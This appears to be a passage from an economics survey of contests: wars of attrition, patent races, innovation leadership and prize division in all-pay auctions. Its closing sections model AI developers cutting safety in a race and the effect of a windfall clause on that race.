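If winning is worth 100 to A and 80 to B, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, B leaves at once 60 per cent of the time. If B stays, the two fight as before. A's overall chance of winning rises from 44 to about 78 per cent. If only one firm in a thousand is stubborn, B leaves at once 75 per cent of the time.

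*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt 2005) reaches a starker conclusion for two contenders with private values. To get a single equilibrium, it changes the game slightly in one of three ways. Each contender may have a small chance of being unable to quit, the winner may have to pay a small part of the difference between its own limit and the loser's, or the war may end at a distant deadline with the winner drawn by lot. Under any of these changes, threatening to fight for ever can leave a contender worse off, so only one with a very high value would do it.

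Suppose that A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, and B's anything from 0 to 100. As the change to the game shrinks towards nothing, B gives up almost at once, whatever its value. B leaves even if the prize is worth 95 to it and 10 to A, because B does not know A's value and A is more likely than B to be willing to fight for a very long time. As a result, the contender that values the prize less wins it 42 per cent of the time. Raising the top of A's range from 100 to 120 cuts total spending in Myatt's war from 33.3 to almost nothing, whereas in the all-pay auction it raised the total from 33.3 to 36.3.

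Who quits depends on each contender's chance of placing an extremely high value on winning. If values follow bell-shaped distributions, a contender may yield to a rival whose average value is lower but whose spread is wider. Myatt infers that contenders may gain from activities that make them look keener to win than they are.

His result holds only if the change to the game is extremely small, and he acknowledges that with a larger change, the weaker contender leaves quickly rather than instantly. His formulas show that the effect grows slowly as the change shrinks. If each contender has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to quit, B with a value of 50 gives up at the same moment as A with a value of 34, so A has an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. Even if the chance is one in a million, B with a value of 50 holds out as long as A with a value of 7.

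*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2026) extends the analysis to more than two unequal players. Each waits for another to provide something that would benefit them all, as when several countries would each like a neighbour to restore order on a common border. The war of attrition ends when one player gives in and takes on the task, so only one has to quit and all the others win. The players who value the benefit most give in first, because they lose most from delay. This reverses the order in a war over a prize, where the players with the highest values hold out longest.

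Suppose that providing the benefit costs 50 and that a country discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If it values the benefit at 80, its net gain from acting is 30, and a year's delay costs it 3. It would save 50 if another country acted instead, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 6 per cent a year. If it values the benefit at 100, the chance must be at least 10 per cent a year.

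These differences lead to two patterns. First, at most one player may give in at the very start. It does so if it values the benefit so highly that the others are never likely enough to act soon to make waiting worthwhile. Second, some players will not act before a certain "activation time", however much they value the benefit, because others are still likely to act first. This delay requires at least three players. Typically only two are active at first, and the others join one by one. Li assumes that each player may value the benefit at less than the cost of providing it, and so never provide it. Without such stubborn players, there can be many equilibria.

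A reputation for caring about the prize helps a contender in Myatt's model, because its rival leaves, but a reputation for caring about the common benefit hurts a player in Li's model, because the others wait and it ends up paying for the benefit sooner. In very large groups whose members have the same costs and discount rates, the share of the benefit lost to delay equals the cost of providing it divided by the highest value any member could place on it. If providing it costs 50 and the highest possible value is 200, everyone loses a quarter of the benefit to delay.

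### Would unequal firms fight at all?

Myatt objects to the usual practice of studying only symmetric equilibria, and cites Bulow and Klemperer, as well as Krishna and Morgan, as examples. Real contenders nearly always differ a little, and when they do, there is no symmetric equilibrium to select. He sees no reason why they should settle on a nearly symmetric one. If instant exit is the right prediction, a war of attrition alone cannot explain long strikes, delayed economic reforms or drawn-out battles over standards. The orderly exit in Bulow and Klemperer's model would also be in doubt, since in Myatt's model the contender that leaves may be the one that values the prize more. The slow convergence in his formulas weakens the objection, because firms that differ only slightly would still fight if there were even a modest chance that one of them could not quit.

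A similar dispute concerns firms that know everything about each other but face an uncertain market. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon argued that neither of two such firms will fight in equilibrium if they would get different amounts for their assets when they left. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, reply that this argument omits a kind of random strategy in which a firm may quit only when market conditions hit a particular level. In their example, the firm with the less valuable assets sometimes leaves at one level, while the other always leaves if conditions fall to a lower one. Between the two levels, both firms may stay and fight.

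Décamps and colleagues concede that this adds equilibria instead of reducing their number, but they argue that the new equilibria have a testable consequence. While the fight lasts, the two firms' market values should move in opposite directions, whereas in the corresponding equilibrium between identical firms both values stay constant.

Agastya and McAfee have a different explanation for why a weak contender such as Netscape kept fighting Microsoft in the browser market. They model the war as a series of battles, each of which moves the front one step towards one side's defeat. Suppose a firm would lose 100 if defeated, discounts each round by 10 per cent, and is one lost battle away from defeat. It will spend up to 17 on the next battle even if it expects to lose the war, because winning delays defeat by at least two rounds. If the front is far enough from both ends, the two sides may instead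 reach a stalemate in which neither spends anything.

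## Does a lead end a race or intensify it?

Unlike players in a war of attrition, firms doing research get closer to the prize as they go, and their rivals may be able to see how far they have got. The earliest models of patent races left this progress out.

### When nobody can be ahead

Suppose n firms are looking for an invention worth 100 to whoever finds it first. Each firm chooses a discovery rate x, its chance per year of succeeding if it has not done so yet. Past research does not raise this chance, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer than one that has just started. A higher x costs more, and each further increase costs more than the last.

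Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays its whole research cost, c(x), at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's paper, assumed instead that each firm pays c(x) every year until somebody wins. With a discount rate r and a prize V, a firm's expected profit is

Paid up front: xᵢV/(r + x₁ + … + xₙ) − c(xᵢ)

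Paid as the race runs: (xᵢV − c(xᵢ))/(r + x₁ + … + xₙ)

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets the two models side by side. Each firm works faster until the extra cost, c′(x), equals the extra gain. If all firms choose the same rate, this means

Paid up front: c′(x) = V(r + (n − 1)x)/(r + nx)²

Paid as the race runs: c′(x) = V − Π

where Π is a firm's expected profit from the race. In Loury's model, the right-hand side falls as n rises from two upwards. The money is spent whoever wins, so extra rivals discourage each firm, as in the all-pay auction. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm that wins gains V but gives up its place in the race, which was worth Π. More rivals make that place worth less, so winning at once becomes more attractive and each firm works faster.

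The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent and costs of 300x² up front or 187.5x² a year. These costs make the discovery rates identical when there are two firms.

| Number of firms | Up front: rate of each | Up front: cost to each | Up front: average years to discovery | Running: rate of each | Running: expected cost to each | Running: average years to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
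| 2 | 0.200 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 0.200 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 0.221 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 0.240 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.253 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Vickers objects to other economists' description of Loury's result and Lee and Wilde's as opposites, because Loury's concerns a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's a yearly rate of spending. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm's yearly spending rises from 7.5 to 12.0 as the number of firms grows from two to ten, but its expected total spending falls because the race ends sooner. Loury's model fits a firm that must build a laboratory before it can start, while Lee and Wilde's fits one that mainly pays researchers' salaries.

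Both models also assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. Vickers finds that fewer firms stay active when their luck is more closely linked. He also doubts that these models describe races at all, since no firm can ever be ahead.

### When a month's lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's discovery rate rises with experience. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises by 0.02 with each year of research, research costs 10 a year, and firms don't discount the future. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit of 11.4 from a prize of 100. If two equal firms both carried on until one succeeded, each would expect to lose 12.7. Now suppose firm A starts a month before firm B, each can see whether the other is still active, and a firm that stops cannot come back.

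If both firms are still in the race when A has about a year and a half of experience, A can expect to break even from then on, even if B never leaves. B, a month behind, would still expect a loss, so A will stay and B will quit. Shortly before that point, A would also stay, because it knows that B is about to leave and that the race will then be profitable. B therefore has no reason to hold on until then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so B never enters.

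Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. A lead of a day would have the same effect as a lead of a month. Discovery is random, and B would have had an almost even chance of coming first, but it stays out because it cannot overtake A in experience and so can never become the favourite and force A to leave.

The result holds only if two firms in the race can't both expect a profit. If research cost 7 a year instead of 10, two firms could each expect a profit of about 6, and B would enter despite A's lead.

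### How a follower stays in

A follower has a reason to continue if it might get ahead, and Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it can do so. One is a breakthrough. Suppose research has two stages, and a firm completes each at a rate of 0.2 a year. The first stage costs 8 a year and the second costs 10. The prize is still 100, and there is no discounting.

A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of 50, while two firms in the second stage expect 25 each. If A has reached the second stage and B hasn't, B's research is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5 a year to it. That is less than the 8 it costs, so B quits. At the start, each firm is therefore competing for a breakthrough worth 50 and expects a profit of 5. If both always carried on to the end, each would expect to lose 5. Both can still enter because each knows that the first breakthrough will make one of them quit.

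In this example, the firms are equally placed until the breakthrough. If experience raises the chance of a breakthrough, a firm can start behind and still compete, because a lucky discovery would put it ahead. But it may drop out if it goes too long without one. A late breakthrough is worth less to the follower, because by then the leader may have enough experience to continue despite it.

A follower can also catch up before the leader notices. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the firms have a fixed number of steps to cover, and each sees only what its rival did in earlier periods. Suppose each firm can spend 5 per period to take one step or 20 to take two. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

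If the firms are level with four steps left, both sprint. Each spends 40 on work that a lone firm would do for 20. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, because it would still be behind even if it sprinted.

With a gap of one step, neither firm can be predictable. Suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower four. If the leader always walked, the follower would sprint and draw level, but if it always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money. In equilibrium, the leader walks two-thirds of the time. The follower then breaks even on a sprint, which costs it 20 and gives it a two-thirds chance of a level position worth 30. It quits 78 per cent of the time and otherwise sprints. The firms end up level about 15 per cent of the time, after which either may win.

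How far behind a follower can be and still compete depends on how old the leader's information is. If firms see each other's work twice as often, that maximum gap halves. As the delay approaches zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. A larger prize does not bring back a follower that is two steps behind, but it makes firms that are level start sprinting earlier. Secrecy can therefore keep both firms spending when close monitoring could save money by making one give up.

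*Preemption Games with Private Information* models a race in which firms make random progress and can keep it secret. In that model, stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more of their inventions, and firms are most likely to duplicate each other's spending early in the race.

### Effort at each point in the race

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study two contenders who may differ in more than position and who take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. Neither faces any uncertainty, and both reason backwards from the line. If A can afford to finish in one move and B can't, A is in its safe zone and B gives up. If both can finish in one move, whoever moves first wins. Further back, a contender that can afford to move into its safe zone wins in the same way. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and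 competition affects it only at the beginning, if at all.

Vickers works out which contender can make the other quit when moves follow each other very quickly. Suppose that both have the same discount rate and that each one's speed is proportional to the square root of its spending. If the prize is worth 100 to A and 64 to B, A can make B quit as long as A's distance from the finish is less than 1.25 times B's, even if A is somewhat behind. An incumbent firm defending a monopoly may be in A's position, since it often has more to lose than a newcomer has to gain.

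When progress is uncertain, the follower usually keeps trying, though less hard. Vickers analyses a race between two firms in which the first to complete three stages wins. Suppose the prize is 100 and each firm chooses a rate of work x, which is its chance per year of completing its next stage. Working at this rate costs 50x² a year. In equilibrium, a firm's rate is one-hundredth of what completing its next stage would add to its expected profit. If both firms have one stage left, each has an expected profit of 33.3. Success would raise this to 100, so each works at a rate of 0.667. We can use this result to solve the position in which one firm has one stage left and the other has two, and so on back to the start. The table shows a firm's rate in each position.

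| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

At the start, both firms work at 0.299. When one completes a stage, it speeds up slightly to 0.308, while the other slows to 0.190. The first to complete a stage goes on to win about 77 per cent of the time. If it also completes the second stage first, it slows to 0.170 because its rival has almost stopped trying.

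A lead therefore makes this race less intense. When one firm has one stage left and the other has two, their combined rate is 0.63, and it more than doubles to 1.33 if the follower catches up. A firm with two stages left works harder against a rival with three than it would with one stage left against the same rival, so being close to a rival can matter more than being close to the finish. Over the whole race, the two firms together spend about 55 on average.

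The contrast is even sharper in Vickers's tug-of-war, where the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead wins. With a lead of one, the leader works as hard as when the firms were level, and the follower works half as hard. With a lead of two, the leader works half as hard as when the firms were level, and the follower an eighth as hard. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reports the same pattern in its main model. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version that allows for unequal players, again finds, in some cases it can solve exactly, that falling behind discourages effort.

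An experiment published under nearly the same title, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support. Level competitors invested more near the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind. The theory also predicts that a widening gap will leave the leader almost alone in the race, but this did not happen. People may be more reluctant to give up than the theory predicts, or they may simply respond to their own progress, since investment rose with progress throughout the race.

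### Races without a finishing line

A firm that wins one patent usually has to defend its position against rivals seeking the next one. In a model that Johannes Hörner published in 2004, two firms repeatedly choose between high and low effort, with no end date, and the one in front earns more. The leader may work hard even when it is well ahead, because extending its lead can persuade the follower to give up, so effort need not be greatest when the firms are level.

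Models of step-by-step innovation rule out leapfrogging altogether: a laggard has to match the leader's technology before it can improve on it. In the version that Aghion and co-authors published in 2005, two firms are either level or one step apart. Suppose that a leader earns 10 a year, a laggard earns nothing, and a discovery rate x costs 50x² a year. The leader does no research, because it cannot get more than one step ahead. If p is what each firm earns when they are level, and the firms care about the distant future almost as much as the present, a level firm's rate is

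x = √((10 − p)/50)

If level firms avoid competing and earn 5 each, each works at a rate of 0.32, while a laggard works at 0.23. If price competition leaves level firms with no profit, their rate rises to 0.45 and the laggard's falls to 0.19, because level firms have more to gain by pulling ahead and a laggard has less to gain by catching up. The firms are also level only 17 per cent of the time, down from 27, so stronger market competition does not necessarily produce faster innovation.

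Vickers studies a sequence of patents in which each winner gets the best technology available so far. Suppose that one firm can make a product for 20, that its rival's cost is higher, and that a new invention would let either make it for 10. Nobody would pay more than 120, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the rival gains more from the patent as long as its present cost is below 44, so it takes the lead. If they compete on price, the leader gains at least as much as its rival and tends to become dominant.

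### Why laggards gamble

So far, contenders have chosen how hard to work. They may also choose between projects that offer the same average progress but different amounts of risk. Suppose laboratory A leads laboratory B by 10 points with a year to go, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. Each laboratory can follow a cautious plan, with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a bold one, with a standard deviation of 30. The results are independent and follow bell-shaped distributions.

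If both laboratories are cautious, B wins 24 per cent of the time. If B switches to the bold plan, its chance rises to 38 per cent. The bold plan's wide spread of results makes a terrible one more likely, but B would lose with an average one anyway. A prefers to stay cautious, because B's chance would rise to 41 per cent if A were bold too.

Luís Cabral studied how much risk research rivals choose to take, and Anderson and Cabral later extended this work to a contest that continues over time. They found that patient contenders play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under some conditions, both also take risks when they are nearly level, so one of them soon becomes dominant. The only risk in these models is that a project fails; they do not include a hazard that the contenders share.

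With more than two contenders, even evenly matched laboratories have a reason to gamble. If two equal laboratories compete, switching from the cautious plan to the bold one leaves a laboratory's chance of winning at 50 per cent. If the others stay cautious, the switch raises its chance from 33 to 43 per cent with three laboratories, and from 10 to about 31 per cent with ten. An average result is unlikely to beat nine rivals, and finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

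### More than two contenders

Loury's and Lee and Wilde's results hold for any number of firms, but Fudenberg and colleagues' proof and Vickers's table of efforts cover only two. The table would be harder to extend than the other results, because with three firms each one's effort would depend on its distance from both rivals. Vickers states that the result for the 1985 race without uncertainty extends directly to any number of players.

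In the example with a breakthrough, if ten firms start the first stage, each has an expected profit of 1 instead of 5, so all ten are willing to enter. Once one of them reaches the second stage, each of the remaining nine would lose money by continuing, even if the other eight had left. All nine therefore quit at once, leaving a monopoly. The number of firms early in a race can thus be a poor guide to how many will remain at the end.

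The number of contenders has a less obvious effect if firms can choose when to enter a growing market. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) analyses this case with two firms. Suppose that entry costs 100, the market grows by 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. By the paper's formulas, a firm with no rivals would wait until it could earn 10 a year. It would break even by entering when profits were only 5 a year, but it does better by postponing the expense.

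A firm with a rival risks coming second if it waits. Suppose that two firms in the market would each earn 44 per cent of what a single firm would earn, as in a standard model where firms choose quantities. Each firm would rather enter first when a single firm could earn 10 a year than come second, so each tries to move just before the other. This pushes the first entry earlier until going first is no better than going second, which happens when a single firm could earn 6.4 a year. The second firm waits until that figure reaches 22.5.

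This race depends on the cost of imitation. If the second firm could enter for less than about 69, each would prefer to let the other go first, and the race would become a war of attrition. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues contrast ordinary medicines, which rivals can copy cheaply without patent protection, with vaccines, whose production methods are hard to work out from the finished product. They find that the firms' combined value is highest at the boundary between a race and a war of attrition, where neither firm hurries or waits for the other.

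Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, and Bouis, Huisman and Kort, studied such games with more than two firms and found that an extra rival can delay the first move. The example shows why. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the profits that a single firm could earn at the times of the first and second entries. If going first and going second are equally good, then

5/Y₁ + 5/Y₂ = 1

so an earlier second entry means a later first one. The first firm is paying for a period alone in the market. A third firm shortens that period, because the second now has to hurry to get in before the third. The table assumes that three firms would each earn 25 per cent of a single firm's profit, and four firms 16 per cent.

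| Number of firms that could enter | A single firm's yearly profit at first entry | A single firm's yearly profit at second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – |
| 2 | 6.4 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 18.2 |

Adding a third firm delays the first entry by about two years and eight months. Adding a fourth makes the first entry earlier again, because the third firm now hurries to enter before the fourth. That hurry makes third place less attractive and gives the second firm less reason to rush. The first firm can then expect to be alone in the market for longer, so entering earlier becomes worthwhile.

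## Does sharing the prize calm the race?

In most of the races described so far, only first place is worth much, but many real contests also reward second and third place. In the simplest model, dividing the prize more evenly calms the race only if the contender in last place gets something too.

Suppose that three equally able laboratories compete in an all-pay auction with prizes of 60, 30 and 10 for first, second and third place. A laboratory that spends almost nothing will almost certainly come last, but it still gets 10. As in the auction with a single prize, every budget in use must be equally profitable, so each laboratory expects a profit of 10. The prizes are worth 100 and the laboratories keep 30 of this, so they spend 70 on average. With n equal contenders and prizes v₁ to vₙ, from first place to last,

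expected profit of each = vₙ, so total spending = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ − n·vₙ

In 1998, Barut and Kovenock analysed this case, and Clark and Riis studied identical prizes. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) simplifies the problem by subtracting the last prize from all the others. Contenders get that amount whatever they do, so it cannot affect how hard they compete.

| Prizes | Contenders | Profit of each | Total spending | Average highest spending |
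|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 3 | 10 | 70 | 36 |
| 33.3 each | 3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 30, 10, 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 44 |

In the last row, a fourth laboratory joins the contest with prizes of 60, 30 and 10. The prize of 10 is no longer guaranteed, so the laboratories compete for it too, and total spending returns to 100. Among equal contenders, sharing therefore lowers spending only to the extent that it raises the payoff for finishing last. A guaranteed payment has to cover everyone who might enter, and it may attract firms that would otherwise stay out. With ten contenders, a guarantee of 10 each would use up the whole prize.

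Dividing the prize between first and second place still makes spending less extreme. With prizes of 50, 50 and 0, no laboratory spends more than 50, and the standard deviation of total spending is 26 instead of 52.

### A second prize for unequal contenders

*The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two contenders, A and B, are much stronger than a third, C. A and B value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, while C values them at 4 and 2. C stays out, so A and B are each sure of at least the second prize. They compete only for the difference between the prizes and spend 2.5 each on average.

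This calm depends on C's weakness. If C valued the prizes as highly as A and B do, the three would spend 15 in total instead of 5. Even a weaker C would disturb A and B if the second prize were worth more than 2.5 to it, because a small budget would then beat exactly one rival often enough to be profitable.

Dividing one prize in two can reduce or increase spending when contenders differ. In the earlier example with a prize worth 100 to A, 80 to B and 60 to C, total spending was 72. If two contenders each get half the prize, each half is worth 50 to A, 40 to B and 30 to C. A and B can each be sure of a half by spending just over 30, the most C would spend. Total spending falls to about 54, although the loser still gets nothing.

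Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A but only 40 each to B and C. With a single prize, B and C often give up, and the three spend about 28 in total. If the prize is split into two halves, A can take only one, so B and C have more reason to compete, and total spending rises to about 38. Szymanski and Valletti have made a similar case for second prizes in contests with one very strong contender. Adding a second prize can therefore intensify a race that has a dominant leader.

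### Does sharing produce more effort or less?

The examples so far assume that each dollar buys the same amount of effort. If costs are convex, meaning each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, sharing a prize can raise effort without raising spending. Suppose three equal laboratories compete for a pool of 100, and e units of effort cost e². If the winner takes everything, each laboratory's effort averages 5. If first and second place get 50 each, it averages 5.6. Total spending averages 100 in both cases, but effort is higher with the shared prize because there are fewer very large budgets, which buy less effort per dollar.

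Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, prove more generally that making prizes more unequal discourages effort when contenders are identical and costs are convex. Adding contenders also reduces each one's effort. In the winner-take-all example, a fourth laboratory lowers average effort from 5 to 4, though total effort rises slightly. Making the contest bigger also lowers average effort. If two three-laboratory contests merge into one with six laboratories and two prizes of 100, average effort falls from 5 to 4.6.

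An organizer who wants the most effort from identical contenders with convex costs should give equal prizes to everyone except the contender in last place. Giving last place the same prize would reduce effort to zero.

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, reach a different conclusion about contenders who differ in ability and each know only their own. They show that a single prize produces the most total effort if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last (linear or concave costs). One of their examples has three contenders whose cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The table applies their formulas to a pool of 100.

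| | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the ablest possible contender | 155 | 61 |
| Effort of a contender of middling ability | 30 | 42 |
| Average total effort | 136 | 116 |
| Average total spending | 84 | 79 |

A second prize encourages contenders of middling ability, who seldom come first. But the ablest contenders no longer need to beat everyone to win a prize, and they cut their effort by more than the others raise theirs. Effort falls by a larger proportion than spending because most of the reduction comes from contenders who spend least per unit of effort. Moldovanu and Sela add that an organizer who wants to minimize effort, and can award at most two prizes, should make them equal. But if costs rise with the square of effort, the encouragement to weaker contenders matters more, and the division between two prizes that produces the most effort in this example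 is about 63 to 37.

The disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about the shape of the costs and about whether contenders know each other's abilities. If they are equally able and know it, they make no profit unless there is a prize for last place, so with linear costs, moving money between the higher prizes leaves total effort unchanged. If abilities are private, contenders keep some of the prize as profit, and in the example a second prize raises their total profit from 16 to 21. Baranski and Goel find that with linear costs, any uncertainty about abilities makes a single prize best, as long as every contender's ability comes from the same distribution.

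They also show that the effect of inequality among the lower prizes depends on how likely contenders are to be weak. Suppose that four laboratories each have linear costs of effort, which are high for weak laboratories and low for strong ones. Moving money from the third prize to the second increases total effort only if each laboratory's chance of being weak is below two-thirds. Above that level, the loss of effort from weak laboratories outweighs the gain from strong ones.

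*Performance-maximizing large contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2020) studies contests with so many contenders that each can predict almost exactly how a given performance will rank. The method works whether or not contenders know each other's abilities. Olszewski and Siegel find that when each further improvement takes more effort than the last, the prize list that maximizes performance typically has many prizes that decline gradually in value. If the first bit of performance takes almost no effort, nearly every contender should get a prize.

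With linear costs, a range of prizes is also best when contenders value each extra dollar less than the one before, but only part of the field should receive them. Suppose contenders' strengths are evenly spread between zero and a maximum, and a prize's value to them rises with the square root of the money. Under Olszewski and Siegel's formulas, the bottom half of the field should get nothing, the contender who beats three-quarters of the field should get 1.5 times the budget per contender, and the winner should get six times that budget per contender.

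These results assume that contenders care only about the average outcome. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, study identical contenders who are disappointed when they get less than they might have. A chance P of winning a prize of d, with nothing for losing, is worth

[P − θP(1 − P)]·d

to such a contender, where θ measures aversion to loss. If θ is 2, a one-in-three chance of winning 100 is worth −11, so the contender would rather not enter. A two-in-three chance of winning 50 is worth 11. Ryvkin and Wu find that equal prizes for all but last place still produce the most effort if the organizer knows little about costs except that they are convex. When aversion to loss is strong, however, last place should get a smaller prize instead of nothing, partly because this makes entering more attractive. A consolation prize can then increase effort instead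 of reducing it.

### A promise to share extreme profits

In 2020, O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that AI developers adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits they later make. The clause was meant to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether it would also make a race safer. They add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which firms cut safety to get ahead.

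When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it. Its safety level is then Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two firms and e is enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40 per cent.

The clause adds two quantities. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and d measures how much worse firms consider this use of the money than keeping it. Like enmity, d ranges from 0, where the donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. If the prize is worth 1 and the winner's safety level is s, the expected payoffs are

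Winner: s·(1 − τd)

Each loser: s·[(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]

The donation is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so the firms compete only for what the winner keeps. They behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The table continues the example with d = 0.2 and a prize of 100.

| Share pledged | Enmity the firms act on | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff |
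|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 72% | 65 | 47 |
| 65.2% | 0.20 | 100% | 87 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 80 | 80 |

The leader does best with a pledge of 65.2 per cent, the smallest that makes the race completely safe. A larger pledge gives away more money without making the race safer. The leader would benefit from some pledge as long as d is below about 0.71. But if the gap were 0.5 or more, the leader would be completely safe without a pledge, and it would lose from any donation it valued less than the money itself.

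Firms may also sign before they know who is ahead. In the main example of Bova and colleagues, two firms have capabilities that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and enmity is 0.5. They would agree to give away the whole prize if d were below about 0.42. By the same formulas, the limit is about 0.67 with five firms and 0.81 with ten. More firms make the race more dangerous, so firms gain more from making it safe. With five or ten firms, they may sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than give it away.

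A full pledge makes winning and losing equally attractive, much like an equal division of the prize in the all-pay auction, where the laboratories would stop spending altogether. The safety race model treats capabilities as fixed, so it cannot show whether firms would do less research if they expected to give away the proceeds. Bova and colleagues note that extreme profits are unlikely, so a firm that signs a pledge gives up little of its expected income.

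### Would firms keep the promise?

In Bova and colleagues' scheme, the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs. This prevents a firm from benefiting from a safer race without making the pledge itself, but it also gives every firm a veto. A larger field therefore has more to gain from this condition, but also more firms that could block the pledge. A developer outside the negotiations, perhaps because it was working in secret, would still want to win the whole prize.

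Even if everyone signs, the winner may refuse to pay. By then it might be powerful enough to obstruct legal proceedings, as O'Keefe and co-authors recognized. Bova and colleagues answer that firms have so much to gain from the clause that they will look for ways to make their promises credible. However, firms have this incentive before the race, and the winner decides whether to pay afterwards, when it would rather keep the money. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, they compete as if there were no clause, and in the example the chance of avoiding disaster returns to 40 per cent. The clause therefore needs enforcement that works against the winner, which the model does not include.

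Firms might also want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that they rarely would, because a clause is often easier to agree on when capabilities are known. But the clause that suits a leader at that point may be much weaker than the one it signed. If firms have pledged the whole prize and d is 0.2, the leader can expect 80 with the clause. It would do better without the clause if its safety level would then be above 80 per cent, which in the main example requires a capability gap of more than 0.4. Gaps that large occur in 64 per cent of races with two firms, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten, so an early promise is more likely to last in a crowded race.

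### Is the AI prize winner-take-all?

The value of a promise to share depends on how unequal the prize would be without one. A reason to expect a winner-take-all prize is that the first firm to build a sufficiently powerful system could use it to stay ahead, perhaps by automating its own research, winning most of the market, or gaining enough power to prevent others from catching up. Bova and colleagues consider "transformative" AI, which by definition would bring practically irreversible changes. A rival that finished a year later might then have nothing left to win.

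There are also reasons to expect several prizes. Rivals can imitate a successful system, hire the people who built it or specialize in uses that the leader neglects. Customers may want a second supplier so that they don't depend on the first, and Moldovanu and Sela note that runners-up in procurement contests often become second suppliers. They also say that many examples in *The Winner-Take-All Society*, a 1995 book by Frank and Cook, are really contests with several prizes.

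These arguments may both be right, because they concern different prizes. A market for AI services could support several profitable firms, and the first developer of a much more powerful system could still gain a lasting advantage over all of them. The success of several firms today would then be weak evidence that the later prize will be shared. A government worried about military dominance may also believe there is only one prize, even if investors see many.

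In the safety race, whether the prize is shared matters because it affects enmity, which is how bad a rival's victory is for a contender compared with a disaster. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 20 per cent if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, 40 per cent if it is half as bad and 100 per cent if it is one-fifth as bad. Contenders act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in a winner-take-all prize is as dangerous as a correct one. Bova and colleagues acknowledge a concern raised by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh that describing AI development as a race may encourage people to treat it as one.

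Even if AI has room for several winners, the contest for those places may be just as expensive as a contest for a single prize. Suppose the market can support four developers, each earning 25, and five equally able firms compete for the places in an all-pay auction. One of them will get nothing, so together they will spend 100 on average, as much as they would on a single prize of 100.

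## How far will AI developers cut safety in order to win?

In the safety race of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its technology can cause a disaster. The full model has n teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

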